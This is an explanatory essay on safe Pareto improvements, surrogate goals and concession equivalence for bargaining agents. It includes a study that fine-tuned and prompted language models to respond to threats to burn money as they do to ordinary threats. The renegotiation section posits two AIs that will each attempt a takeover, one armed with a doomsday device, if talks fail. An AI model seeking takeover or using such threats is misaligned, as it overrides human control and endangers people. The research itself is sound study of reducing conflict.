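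Token games make the search easier because the players don't have to fit the new game into their existing actions and only need to find *m* and *b* for each player. Sauerberg and Oesterheld find these values with linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution under constraints that involve only sums and fixed multiples of the unknowns. When the players can pay each other, the constraints are that no player loses in any outcome and that the new payoffs never add up to more than the largest total available in the original game.

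The constraints explain the numbers in Chicken with Concede. If the formula is the same for both players, the outcome that gave 5 and 1 gives a total of 6*m* + 2*b*, which can't exceed 8. The player who had 5 must still get at least 5, so 5*m* + *b* must be at least 5. Together these require *m* to be at least 0.5, and if *m* is 0.5, *b* must be 2.5. A larger *m* would make the crash worse, so no formula that treats the players alike makes the crash less harmful than Sauerberg and Oesterheld's does.

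Similar reasoning shows why some games have no token SPI. If nobody can gain in some outcome without making another player worse off, the formula must leave that outcome unchanged. In ordinary Chicken without payments, this is true of both outcomes in which one driver wins. Each player's formula must then turn 5 into 5 and 1 into 1, and the only formula that does this leaves every payoff unchanged. Delegates with altered goals avoid this problem because the payoffs they act on can differ from those their principals receive. If the principals can also assign any feasible outcome to each combination of tokens, Oesterheld and Conitzer show that a single outcome with room for improvement is enough for an SPI.

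Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) distinguish how hard it is to reason about a given list of games from how hard it is to search for new ones. They represent the problem as a binary constraint structure, in which each game is a variable whose value is the outcome the players would reach, and each assumption about behaviour restricts which outcomes of two games can occur together. Suppose that deleting a dominated action turns game A into game B, and that game C is isomorphic to B. The agent can combine these two relations to infer which outcome of C corresponds to each outcome of A. If every outcome in C is better for everyone than the corresponding outcome in A, C is an SPI on A.

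With arbitrary assumptions about how play in different games corresponds, deciding whether one game is a safe improvement on another is co-NP-complete. One consistent way of playing the games that leaves somebody worse off is enough to prove the change unsafe, but proving it safe may require ruling out a vast number of cases. The assumptions about dominance and isomorphism have a special structure that lets an agent find every safe improvement in a finite list of games in polynomial time, by combining links as in the example. The NP-completeness in the first row of the table comes from the enormous number of games that principals could give their delegates.

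### How often random games have an SPI

Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 actions, with every payoff drawn at random between 0 and 1. They counted how many had an SPI of each kind. They repeated the analysis with a stronger rule for deleting actions, under which a player never uses an action if some lottery over other actions would always be better.

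| What the players can do | Games with an SPI, usual deletion rule | Games with an SPI, stronger rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on one outcome or lottery (simple SPI) | 7.5% | 10.0% |
| The same, with payments | 10.1% | 13.8% |
| Change their delegates' goals and actions | 6.4% | 8.5% |
| The same, with payments | 12.1% | 18.1% |
| Play a token game | 9.0% | 13.5% |
| The same, with the power to destroy their own payoff | 10.6% | 16.4% |
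| Play a token game with payments | 46.3% | 51.6% |

Payments make such a difference to token games partly because they can create an SPI even when no actions are dominated. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give a version of Chicken in which Player 1 gets 6 for winning and Player 2 gets 5. In this game, payments can raise all of Player 1's payoffs below 6 while leaving Player 2's unchanged.

Many of the SPIs in the last row of the table are similarly one-sided. Under the usual deletion rule, 33% of all games had SPIs that could benefit only one player. Both players could gain in about 13% of games, compared with 8% for token games without payments. A player who gains nothing has no reason to refuse such an SPI, but also little reason to put effort into it.

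These percentages compare the value of different powers. An agent that can arrange payments but forgets to consider them would miss most of the SPIs available to it in these games. The percentages don't estimate how often real disputes have an SPI, because a random table rarely resembles a conflict in which both sides know that one outcome would be a catastrophe, and those are the conflicts where SPIs matter most.

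### Where the payoff table comes from

Once someone has filled in the payoff table, the computation can be fast. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's main run took about 17 hours on a laptop, less than a fifth of a second per game. Even for the kinds of SPI that are hard to find in general, an ordinary search was fast enough for games of these sizes. An AI that can write and run code could leave the computation to standard software.

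Filling in the table may take much more work. A dispute between two parties with ten actions each has 100 outcomes and 200 payoffs. With five parties, it has 100,000 outcomes and 500,000 payoffs. A shorter description, such as a tree of possible moves or a set of rules, can avoid listing them all, but it may make the computation harder. Oesterheld and Conitzer suspect that it makes SPIs harder to find, and they point out that even deleting dominated actions is difficult in some formats.

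The agent also has to decide which actions belong in the table. If it leaves out something its counterpart might do, such as launching a surprise attack, it may approve an unsafe change. It also has to estimate what each outcome is worth to a counterpart that may gain by misleading it. The software in the experiments treated two values as equal only if they differed by less than 0.00001, but nobody can estimate the value of an outcome like war that precisely.

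Some payoffs change when the players adopt the new procedure. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention that in Chicken, the winner earns admiration for accepting a grave risk, so a driver who wins by arrangement may not earn it. Payments can also be worth less to the recipient than they cost the payer. If a third of every payment were lost, Player 2 would get only 3.33 in the token game outcome that should give it 5. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that payments lose no value and that the players can always afford them.

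The agent needs to know much less of the table if the parties keep the original game and replace only its worst outcome. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe delegates who choose tokens as if they were playing the original desert game. If both demand the desert, they carry out a peaceful outcome instead of going to war. As with the spare time slot in the scheduling example, the agent only needs to know that both sides prefer the replacement to war. But it must trust the delegates to be as cautious as if war were still possible. When the original threat is made in ordinary language, the agent must judge whether a harmless substitute would get the same response.

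## Matching a harmless threat to a real one

Researchers have already built a judgement of this kind into language models. Suppose a candidate for local office owns a shop and lets an AI system answer letters about the campaign. Someone writes that they will spend $100 on advertisements attacking the shop unless the candidate drops out. This is a default threat, meaning a threat against something the target originally cares about. If the AI has the surrogate goal of preventing threateners from burning their own money, the writer can make a surrogate threat by threatening to burn $100 instead. Either threat costs the writer $100 to carry out, but burning the money does the candidate no harm, whereas the advertisements would damage the shop.

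Suppose the candidate's withdrawal is worth $500 to the writer, and the advertisements would cost the shop $1,000. The AI gives in to the default threat 60% of the time, and the writer always carries it out if the AI refuses. The writer expects to gain 0.6 × 500 − 0.4 × 100 = $260, and the shop expects to lose 0.4 × 1,000 = $400. If the AI also gives in to the surrogate threat 60% of the time, the writer can switch to it and still expect $260, while the shop loses nothing and the candidate has to drop out as often as before.

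The scheme depends on the AI responding to both threats in the same way. If it gave in to the surrogate threat only 50% of the time, the writer would expect $200 from that threat and go back to the advertisements. If it gave in 70% of the time, the writer would expect $320 and gladly burn money, but the candidate would have to drop out more often. People who had not thought the candidate worth threatening might also start making threats.

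### Concession equivalence

DiGiovanni turns this requirement into a definition that doesn't mention goals at all. A target's policy is *α-concession-equivalent* if, for any demand, the target is equally likely to concede to

- a surrogate threat that would cost the threatener *c* to carry out, and
- an equally credible default threat that would cost the threatener *α* × *c*.

If *α* is 1, the AI treats a threat to burn $100 like a threat to spend $100 on hostile advertisements. If *α* is 1.1, it treats the same threat like a threat to spend $110 on them. An AI can follow such a policy without disliking burned money in general, but it must know which default threat the surrogate replaces, what each threat would cost the threatener, and how it would have responded to the default threat.

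The threatener has no reason to prefer the surrogate threat when *α* is exactly 1, but it does when *α* is slightly higher. With *α* at 1.1, a threat to burn about $91 gets the same response as a threat to spend $100 on advertisements. If the AI refuses, the writer saves $9 and the shop avoids the damage. DiGiovanni calls this an approximate SPI because the threatener may raise its demand very slightly, in proportion to what it saves.

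A higher *α* can also make up for a threatener's doubt that the target will take the surrogate threat seriously. Suppose the writer thinks there is a 1% chance that the AI would ignore a threat to burn money. The writer then expects the AI to give in 59.4% of the time, and the surrogate threat is worth $260 only if carrying it out costs no more than about $91. That again requires an *α* of about 1.1. A 5% doubt requires an *α* of about 1.7, and a 10% doubt requires 4.6. If the doubt exceeds about 13%, the advertisements are the better threat even if the surrogate threat costs nothing to carry out. In this example, an *α* slightly above 1 is enough only if the writer is almost certain of the AI's policy.

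### Choosing a surrogate

When Baumann introduced surrogate goals, he set out several other requirements for a good one. One is that it should not interfere with the agent's other goals. Alice's platinum sphere has an exact size so that nobody is likely to make one by accident, which means she would rarely spend anything on preventing it. Burned money is a riskier choice because banknotes also burn in house fires and in works of art. An AI that cared about all burned money might waste its principal's resources on preventing it.

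Baumann's remedy is a dormant surrogate goal, which takes effect only when somebody makes a threat. The agent therefore needs a reliable way to detect threats, and Baumann expects them to be difficult to distinguish from mutually beneficial trade. For example, a supplier who will stop deliveries unless the price rises might be making a threat or offering a trade.

The surrogate should also be separate from the original goal. If Alice's surrogate goal were to prevent murder, a death threat would target both goals at once. Even with separate goals, an extortionist who wants as much pressure as possible might threaten both. Baumann therefore suggests a surrogate that can grow without limit, such as a sphere that Alice dislikes more the larger it is. The extortionist can then increase the pressure by threatening a bigger sphere instead of also threatening her life. Burned money has the same advantage,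 because the extortionist can always threaten to burn more.

Other people's goals complicate the match. A threat to kill Alice also puts pressure on her relatives. If Alice and her relatives each adopted a different surrogate goal, a threat to make Alice's sphere would put pressure only on Alice, so the extortionist might still prefer to threaten her life. Baumann suggests giving similar surrogates to people with similar goals, but he sees no obvious way for them to coordinate. Some might also gain by choosing a surrogate that fewer people share, because they would face fewer threats.

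Baumann wants the surrogate to be close to "threatener-neutral", so that it makes threats neither more nor less attractive. Making threats more attractive helps extortionists, while making them less attractive gives extortionists a reason to punish agents for adopting the surrogate. That punishment would fall on the original goal, because the agent doesn't yet care about the surrogate. Neutrality is hard to maintain because circumstances change. For example, improvements in mining could make platinum spheres cheap while murder remained just as risky. He therefore proposes choosing a surrogate that becomes easier or harder to threaten in the same circumstances as the original goal.

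A threatener must also believe that the target has the surrogate goal. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* notes that people usually infer what an agent cares about from what it does. Alice avoids danger every day, so everyone can see that she wants to live. If her surrogate goal never interferes with her other goals, she never acts on it, and nobody sees evidence that she has it. She could convince observers by spending resources on preventing spheres, but she chose such a rare object to avoid that waste. Baumann hopes that developers can build AI systems whose goals others can inspect directly, so that an AI need not act on a surrogate goal to prove that it has one.

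### When the costs are private

Even if everyone believes in the surrogate goal, neither side may know how attractive each threat is to the other. Baumann points out that the threatener may know more about what it would lose by carrying out each threat, while the target may know more about how bad the damage would be compared with giving in. In the shop example, the writer might own a newspaper with unsold advertising space, so $100 worth of advertisements would cost only $30. The AI would think burning $100 was an equal threat, but the writer would still choose the advertisements. Or the writer might fear a libel suit that the AI doesn't know about. Burning $100 would then be much cheaper for the writer than running the advertisements, and the writer could press the demand harder than before.

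If the target makes the surrogate more attractive to threateners, it will deflect more threats but weaken its bargaining position. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this tradeoff. It first explains that some threateners gain from carrying out a threat, for instance because doing so builds their reputation. If following through always left the threatener worse off, a rational threatener would back down once the target refused, so the target would have no reason to give in. Suppose that the target would lose 20 by giving in and 100 if the threat were carried out. It should give in if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the threatener would follow through. If it correctly puts the chance at 10%, it should refuse, and it will suffer the damage one time in ten.

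Now add a surrogate goal that the threatener fully believes in. Let *θ_O* be the threatener's payoff from carrying out a threat against the original goal and *θ_S* its payoff from carrying out one against the surrogate. Only the threatener knows these two numbers, and it threatens the surrogate when *θ_S* is greater than *θ_O*. If *T* is the damage from the default threat and *p* is the probability that the threatener carries out its threat, the surrogate goal saves the target on average

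*p* × *T* × P(*θ_S* > *θ_O*).

Baumann calculates the target's loss by assuming that the parties would reach the Nash solution. The target then concedes *k*(*T* − *C*)/2, where *C* is what the threatener would lose by carrying out the threat and *k* is the threat's credibility, between 0 and 1. Each unit by which switching to the surrogate lowers *C* therefore raises the concession by *k*/2. The target's average loss is *k*/2 times the average of *θ_S* − *θ_O*, counting negative differences as zero.

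Baumann illustrates this with payoffs that follow two independent normal distributions, each with a standard deviation of 1. The mean of *θ_S* exceeds the mean of *θ_O* by *μ*, which measures how much more attractive the surrogate is on average. The table applies his formulas to a threat that the threatener carries out 5% of the time, with *k* equal to 0.5.

| *μ* | Threats deflected | Bargaining loss | Net gain if *T* = 10 | Net gain if *T* = 100 |
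|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.14 | 0.11 | 2.36 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.30 | 0.08 | 3.50 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.51 | −0.05 | 4.09 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.75 | −0.26 | 4.16 |

A surrogate goal that is, on average, only as attractive as the original goal deflects half of the threats. To deflect 92% of them, the target must accept more than three and a half times the bargaining loss, which is worthwhile if the threat would do 100 units of damage but not if it would do 10. Baumann concludes that a surrogate goal may not be worthwhile at any level of attractiveness, but that it may still be worthwhile when the possible damage is large, as in the cases he proposed surrogate goals for.

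Without private information, the target would need to make the surrogate only infinitesimally more attractive. The model therefore supports choosing a surrogate that resembles the original goal. If the two payoffs have a correlation of 0.9 instead of being independent, the target can deflect the same 92% of threats while losing less than a third as much in bargaining. Burning money and buying advertisements both become easier to afford as the threatener grows richer, which helps keep them matched, though the match is imperfect because only the advertisements can lead to a libel suit.

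### Building the match into a language model

DiGiovanni lists fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) as one way bargaining AIs might give themselves surrogate goals. In April 2026, five researchers, some of whom had worked on SPI theory, published what they believed were the first experiments on this. They wanted language models to respond to threats to burn money the same way they already responded to ordinary threats.

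They built a set of 101 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-4 drafted them, and people reviewed each one twice and corrected most of them. In one scenario, a fraudulent company, ScamCo, wants a restaurant owner, David, to pay for a listing in its business directory. In the default threat, ScamCo will spread damaging rumours about the restaurant if he refuses, at a stated cost to itself. In the surrogate threat, it will burn the same amount of its own money instead. Each scenario also has a pointless threat, such as spending that amount on baking pineapple pizzas. The model has to recommend either giving in or ignoring the threat.

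The models' ordinary behaviour caused two problems even before the researchers added a surrogate goal. Some models never gave in to any threat, so they passed the test trivially by ignoring surrogate threats too. Other models, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones. The researchers suspect that this comes from the models' training text. People rarely make pointless threats, so if a character in a story threatens to bake nine very salty loaves, the other character probably has some reason to mind.

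A model that gives in to everything also passes the test trivially. The researchers therefore used a long baseline prompt to instruct the model to maximize its user's expected benefit, ignore threats that wouldn't hurt the user, and give in to sufficiently harmful and credible ones, with examples of both kinds of threat. The default behaviour in the experiments is thus that of a model with these instructions, not of a model straight from its developer.

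The researchers compared four ways of adding the surrogate goal.

| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Simple prompt | One set of instructions tells the model to treat $1,000 burned by a threatener exactly like $1,000 spent on harming the user, and to change nothing else |
| Fine-tuning | The model trains on examples of the desired responses to surrogate, default and pointless threats |
| Translation | One prompt detects surrogate threats, another rewrites them as default threats, and the baseline prompt then produces a response to the rewritten text |
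| Translation with a fine-tuned translator | The same, but the model that rewrites the threats has trained on matched pairs |

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on 69 scenarios and tested it on the other 32. In the simplest version, they paired each surrogate threat with a response GPT-3.5 had given to the matching default threat, so a prompt about burned money could come with an answer about damaging rumours. This worked surprisingly well, probably because the two threats were so similar, though the researchers had thought it might confuse the model.

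In another version, GPT-4 wrote the responses after reading the simple prompt, so they explicitly discussed surrogate goals. These responses had to give in to surrogate threats as often as GPT-3.5 gave in to the corresponding default threats. For example, if GPT-3.5 gave in to a default threat 2 times in 10 and GPT-4 gave in to the surrogate threat 5 times in 10, the researchers would discard some of the GPT-4 responses that gave in until only 2 in 10 of those left did so. A third version used GPT-4's responses to default threats in place of GPT-3.5's. This worked less well than training GPT-3.5 on its own responses, although GPT-4 was the stronger model.

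All of these training examples included written reasoning before the answer (a chain of thought). Training on answers alone worked poorly. OpenAI's training service gave invalid results when the researchers tried to teach the model a particular mix of answers to one prompt. They could not diagnose the problem because OpenAI publishes little about how the service works.

### Why translation uses separate prompts

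The translation method splits the work among separate prompts, each answered without seeing the others. The first prompt has a model check whether the text contains a coercive threat, whether the threatener proposes to burn actual banknotes, and whether the money belongs to the threatener. If any answer is no, the model responds to the original text as usual. If every answer is yes, a second prompt has a model rewrite the threat and leave the rest of the text unchanged. The model that then chooses a response sees only an ordinary threat and the baseline instructions.

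That model never reads anything about surrogate goals, so it responds to the threat it is given without having to imagine how it would have responded to a different one. If the detection and rewriting are correct, its chance of giving in should be the same as before. The separation also protects the model's other work. A question about mathematics should fail the detection test and reach the model unchanged, whereas the simple prompt puts a long set of instructions about burned money in front of every question.

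The researchers decided against adding a few complete examples to the simple prompt, each pairing a surrogate threat with a response, because no single response is right. If the model would give in to a default threat 25% of the time, it should also give in to the matching surrogate threat 25% of the time. One example cannot show that rate, so the prompt might need four for a single threat, one where the model gives in and three where it doesn't. It is unclear whether a model would learn the rate from them.

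The right rate also depends on the model, so each model would need its own examples. There is no standard line of reasoning for the examples to demonstrate, either. The researchers compare the difficulty to that of writing exemplary reasoning for predicting an election.

Detection and translation are easier to demonstrate because a text either contains a threat to burn money or it doesn't, and a faithful rewrite looks much the same for any model. The researchers could therefore include complete examples in those two prompts. They did not test whether a model could do all three steps equally well in a single chain of thought, so it is unclear how much of the method's success comes from separating the steps and how much from the steps themselves.

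### How the researchers measured a match

For each scenario, the researchers compared the model's original probability of giving in to the default threat with its new probability of giving in to the surrogate threat. They squared the differences and averaged them over the scenarios. A perfect match scores 0, and a score of 0.001 corresponds to a typical difference of about 3 percentage points.

The researchers had to estimate these probabilities by sampling each model 20 times per scenario, and two samples can differ by chance alone. If a model gives in to both threats exactly half the time, the squared difference between the two samples will average 0.025, which is equivalent to a gap of about 16 percentage points. The researchers subtracted an estimate of this sampling error, so the corrected score is negative when the samples differ by less than chance would usually produce. For example,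 if a model gives in 10 times out of 20 to one threat and 12 times out of 20 to the other, the corrected score is about −0.016.

An average can hide a large error. If 100 scenarios matched perfectly and one more was off by 32 percentage points, the average squared error would still be about 0.001. Squaring also removes the direction of each error, which matters a great deal to a threatener. Suppose the AI in the shop example gives in to the surrogate threat 57% of the time instead of 60%. The writer then expects $242 from burning money and $260 from advertising, so the writer advertises. If the AI instead gives in 63% of the time, the writer burns money, and the candidate drops out slightly more often than before. Developers who expect small errors in both directions could choose an *α* somewhat above 1 to make it less likely that the AI gives in too rarely.

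### Which methods worked

With fine-tuning, the new responses to surrogate threats most closely matched the old responses to default threats. Translation was a close second, with or without a fine-tuned translator, and the simple prompt did much worse. The methods ranked in the same order across the language models tested, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. But the translation result for GPT-3.5 is weak, because that model often refused to rewrite threats and gave valid responses in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

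A surrogate goal should also leave the model's response to default threats unchanged, since some threateners will still make them. Fine-tuning and translation achieved this, with corrected scores below 0. The simple prompt changed the response, even though it includes an instruction to react to all other threats as before.

The pointless threats test whether a model has learned to take one harmless threat seriously or now takes any threat seriously. A model that gives in to a threat about pineapple pizzas would invite anyone to extort its user with anything. Fine-tuned models generally did well on this test, but they had an advantage because their training included pointless threats with the instruction to ignore them. Translation also did well, while the simple prompt's effects varied from model to model.

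To test whether the methods interfere with other goals, the researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody makes a threat. In 950 of them the burning would be an accident, and in 266 somebody plans it, often as performance art. Some use the word "threat" in another sense, as when a bush fire threatens a house full of cash. The model has to choose between an action that saves the money and one that serves some other purpose. The researchers measured how much each method changed the model's choices.

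| Method | Typical change in the probability of saving the money |
|---|---|
| Translation | At most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, with a chain of thought | A little over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | About 9 points |
| Simple prompt, without a chain of thought | More than 10 points |

Fine-tuning thus matched threats best, but it changed unrelated decisions more than translation did, and slightly more than the simple prompt with a chain of thought. The score counts changes in either direction, so it doesn't show that the fine-tuned models had come to care about burned money for its own sake. They still failed Baumann's requirement of non-interference more often than the models that used translation. The detection prompt plays the same role as his dormant surrogate goal, since the model's behaviour changes only when somebody makes the relevant kind of threat.

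The researchers also checked whether the surrogate goal made the models worse at ordinary tasks. They tested the models on samples from the standard benchmarks MMLU (general knowledge) and MATH, and on all 164 programming problems in HumanEval. Fine-tuning and translation had little or no effect on the scores. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus much worse, apparently because the model refused more questions, but it did not hurt the similarly capable GPT-4. This suggests that a more capable model is not necessarily more robust to such instructions.

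On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, only the simple prompt lowered scores, and only for a few models. To see whether the models' values changed, the researchers also asked whether they agreed with statements on topics such as seeking power or deferring to experts. Translation left the answers unchanged, while the simple prompt changed them slightly and made GPT-4 refuse far more often.

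The evidence about values is thin. The researchers sampled 100 statements for each of 22 themes but could use only those that every combination of model and method had answered. That left 197 of 2,200, and 45 of the 197 were about deferring to experts. Two themes, extraversion and the desire for wealth, had no usable statements.

The researchers favour translation because it matches threats nearly as well as fine-tuning and has smaller side effects. It also doesn't require access to the model's training, although the model has to process a second prompt for every message and a third whenever it detects a surrogate threat.

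### When nobody supplies the match

The hardest part of the matching was already done in these experiments, because the scenarios pair every surrogate threat with a default threat of the same cost. In David's case, the text states, before ScamCo makes any threat, what it would cost ScamCo to spread rumours. The translator can therefore replace the burned money with rumours. If the text said only that ScamCo would burn $5,000, the translator would have to work out what ScamCo could otherwise have done to David with that money, perhaps posting a few bad reviews or putting his restaurant out of business, and whether it would have done it.

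Two threats with the same dollar cost may also differ in how bad they are for the threatener to carry out. The researchers labelled 69 of the 101 default threats as immoral to carry out, because they involve acts such as hurting somebody or spreading falsehoods. A threatener that carries out such a threat may risk prosecution or lose its reputation, but it can burn its own money legally. If the stated cost leaves out these risks, a model that treats the two threats alike is in effect using an *α* above 1, even though nobody chose that value. Threateners would readily switch to burning money, but they could also make more threats because carrying them out would be less risky.

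When a target can only give in or refuse, it is obvious which response to one threat corresponds to which response to the other, but real targets have more options. The shop owner could answer hostile advertisements with a favourable campaign, and the researchers say it is unclear what the equivalent response to burned money would be. If a default threat would draw in an ally of the target but burning money would not, a simple rewrite doesn't capture that difference either.

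No threatener in the experiments adapted to the model. The dataset has an option for the threatener to argue that the target should care about the burned money, but the reported results don't use it. A real threatener could try many wordings and keep the one that the translator turns into the most frightening default threat. It could also look for surrogate threats that the detector misses, and return to default threats if the detector missed too many. The researchers suggest that future work could directly measure how much other agents can extract from the target with each kind of threat. This would reveal exploitable errors that don't show up in an average over fixed scenarios.

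Every experiment used burned money as the surrogate, including a variant in which the researchers trained GPT-3.5 only on scenarios where carrying out the default threat would be immoral and tested it on the rest. The experiments therefore don't test whether a model that has learned to treat burned money like hostile advertising would do the same for a platinum sphere, let alone whether it would recognize a different kind of SPI.

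The models are also old. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024, two years before they published, and the versions of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus come from the same period. Newer models may follow the simple prompt more precisely or have no trouble rewriting threats. They may also respond differently to threats, which would change the behaviour that the surrogate goal has to reproduce. DiGiovanni reported in 2026 that current models were mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs even with substantial context, though he based this on informal experience rather than a test of this kind. A model using the translation method doesn't need that reasoning, because the developers have already decided which threats to match and why.

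## Predicting how the counterpart will respond

An agent can be right that a proposed change is an SPI and still end up worse off by agreeing to it, because the guarantee doesn't cover a counterpart that bargains harder in response. DiGiovanni describes three risks. A counterpart that also takes part in the SPI may demand more because conflict has become less harmful. A counterpart that refuses to take part may also demand more. Finally, both sides may want an SPI but insist on different ones and end up with none.

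### A renegotiation program, line by line

In DiGiovanni's example, two AIs, A and B, negotiate over the values they will give a successor. If they fail to agree, each will try to take over. Both submit their programs to a central server at the same time. A's original program demands a 50% share for its own values no matter what. B's demands 80% and triggers a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130%, so B triggers the device.

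A renegotiation program keeps the original demand, but if conflict results and the counterpart has made the same kind of commitment, it proposes a less harmful outcome. Here both sides propose a contest in which each still attempts a takeover but neither uses a doomsday device. The table describes A's program.

| Line of A's program | What happens in this dispute |
|---|---|
| 1. Check whether B's program also renegotiates. If not, go to line 6. | It does. |
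| 2. Work out what the two original programs would do against each other. | A demands 50%, B demands 80%, and B triggers the device. |
| 3. Look up what each side would accept in place of that outcome. | Both would accept the contest. |
| 4. If the two answers match, carry out A's part of the replacement. | A enters the contest, and B leaves the device alone. |
| 5. If they don't match, do what A's original program did in line 2. | Not needed |
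| 6. If B's program doesn't renegotiate, run A's original program against it. | Not needed |

A demands 50% whichever line applies, and B's program likewise always demands 80%. DiGiovanni calls this demand preservation. Only line 4 changes what A does.

Suppose that full control of the successor's values is worth 100 to either side, and that a share of control is worth the same share of 100. The device is worth −100 to each side. The contest is worth 0 to each, because it destroys as much as either side can expect to win. With these two original programs, renegotiating therefore leaves each side 100 better off.

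### When cheaper conflict raises demands

Suppose B hasn't settled on its demand. It can ask for 50%, which A will accept, or for 80%, which A will accept with probability *c*. If a refusal leads to the device, asking for 80% is worth 80*c* − 100(1 − *c*) to B, which is more than 50 only if *c* is above about 83%. If a refusal leads to the contest, asking for 80% is worth 80*c*, which is more than 50 if *c* is above 62.5%.

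If B puts *c* at 70%, it will ask for 50% when A rejects the SPI and 80% when A accepts it. If A accepts the SPI and turns out to be unwilling to give in, A will get 0 from the contest instead of 50 from a deal. DiGiovanni compares the problem to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks.

Seeing B demand 80% isn't enough for A to tell whether this has happened, because B might have demanded 80% anyway. A has to know what B would have demanded if A had rejected the SPI. DiGiovanni suggests that counterparts will take part only if doing so doesn't encourage higher demands, and he offers two ways to make that condition precise:

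- *Participation independence*: an agent's demands are the same as if its counterpart had not taken part in the SPI.
- *Foreknowledge independence*: an agent's demands are the same as if it had known beforehand that its counterpart would not take part.

An agent can meet the condition about participation and fail the one about foreknowledge. DiGiovanni's example is an agent that behaves as follows.

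| Situation | The agent's demand |
|---|---|
| The counterpart takes part | 60% |
| The counterpart doesn't take part, and the agent didn't know this when it set its demand | 60% |
| The counterpart doesn't take part, and the agent knew this when it set its demand | 50% |

An agent might end up like this if it expects most of its counterparts to use SPIs and fixes its demand before it learns about any particular one. It asks for 60% because it expects conflict to do it little harm on average.

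A counterpart still has good reason to join an SPI with this agent, because the agent demands 60% either way and joining makes any conflict less harmful. This is DiGiovanni's argument for participation independence. But the agent's demand can hurt counterparts that can't or won't join. If one of them demands 50%, it ends up in an unmitigated conflict with an agent that would have settled for 50% if it had known whom it was dealing with.

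Foreknowledge independence rules this out. DiGiovanni is less sure of the exact argument for requiring it, but he reports that some SPI researchers consider it important. One attraction is that developers who gave their AI an SPI could be confident that they weren't making conflict with non-users more likely. DiGiovanni also quotes Oesterheld, who raises a similar worry over a longer period: if he plans to hand his resources to an AI with surrogate goals in 20 years, counting on those goals shouldn't change many of his decisions in the meantime.

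The two conditions also differ in how much an observer must find out. If the parties commit at the same moment, neither can adjust its demand to the other's choice, so programs like the one in the table satisfy participation independence. Committing simultaneously doesn't guarantee foreknowledge independence, because the parties can still act on what they expect. Those expectations may have shaped an AI's training or instructions long before the negotiation began, and its final program may contain no trace of them.

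Surrogate goals might help here if an AI adopts them before it sets its demands. The AI will then mind if a threat against the surrogate goal is carried out, so it has a reason not to demand too much. If it adopts the surrogate goal afterwards, it has nothing to lose from surrogate threats when it sets its demands. DiGiovanni concludes that it matters more for developers to get this order right if foreknowledge independence turns out to be necessary.

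### A counterpart that refuses to take part

If B rejects the SPI, line 6 makes A act as it would have without one. But B's program can read all of A's program, including the lines about renegotiation, and B may take A's willingness to renegotiate as a sign of weakness. Accepting SPIs only from counterparts that satisfy participation independence doesn't protect A here, because this B rejects the SPI. A therefore has to predict how counterparts that don't join the SPI will react to its willingness to join.

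Even a small chance that the counterpart will raise its demand can outweigh the benefit. Suppose half of A's possible counterparts would take part, and that one dispute in ten with them would otherwise end with the device. Turning those disasters into contests is worth 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 = 5 to A on average. Suppose also that A would normally reach an even split with the other half, but that some of them would raise their demand to 80% on seeing A's program, and that A would refuse. A would then get −100 instead of 50, a loss of 150. Being willing to renegotiate is therefore a mistake if more than one in fifteen of the counterparts that don't take part would raise their demand.

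### Different SPIs, and lists of fallbacks

Even if neither side raises its demand, line 4 applies only if both programs name the same replacement. A might accept only a coin toss for full control, worth 50 to each side, while B accepts only a lottery that B wins 80% of the time. Either lottery would be far better for both than the device, but because the programs name different lotteries, B triggers the device. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. To avoid this problem with a program like A's, an agent would have to predict exactly which replacement its counterpart will name.

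*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* makes this easier by letting each program submit a list of acceptable outcomes. A could list every outcome that gives B at most 50, and B could list every outcome that gives A at most 20. Both lists then include an outcome worth 20 to A and 50 to B. The parties can reach it with a lottery that gives A full control 20% of the time, gives B full control 50% of the time, and leads to the contest the remaining 30%. This wastes 30 of the possible 100, but neither side has to guess what the other will propose.

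When the lists have several outcomes in common, both programs use a shared rule to choose one that neither side can improve on without hurting the other. The paper argues that the parties have little reason to fight over this rule, because a party can offset an unfavourable rule by shortening its list. They must still agree on a rule, just as they must agree on a programming language, but no rule has to leave either side worse off.

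A fixed list can leave A worse off, however. Suppose B would accept an outcome worth 30 to A and −10 to B, which is still much better for B than the device. If A's list also includes the contest, the rule might select the contest, and A would get 0 instead of 30. The programs in the paper therefore make their lists depend on the counterpart's program. A first works out what would happen with its original list, then adds outcomes that leave A at least as well off and raise B's payoff only as far as a certain minimum.

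That minimum is the least B could get from any efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody can do better without making somebody else worse off. In this dispute, an efficient outcome divides the whole 100 between A and B, and the least either side can get is 0. So when the programs would otherwise trigger the device, A can add the contest to its list.

A has a reason not to offer B a fallback worth more than 0. If B could count on getting 30 after a failed negotiation, it would refuse every deal that gave it less than 30. With a fallback worth 0, B does no better when the negotiation fails than when it gives in completely.

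### The theorem and its assumptions

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé use these programs to prove two results in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. They first show that a player never expects to do worse by turning its original program into a renegotiation program. If the counterpart doesn't agree to the same replacement, both sides act as they would have before and the payoffs are unchanged. If it does agree, the replacement is at least as good for both. The player therefore doesn't need to know how likely the counterpart is to agree.

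The stronger result is that, with lists, a player expects to do at least as well by adding fallbacks of the kind just described to any program it is considering. If every player adds them, each gets at least the payoff from the efficient outcome it likes least, even if the players' beliefs about one another are wrong. In the successor dispute, this guarantees each side at least 0. Macé and colleagues point out that two parties will avoid total annihilation if each would rather give in to any demand than face it.

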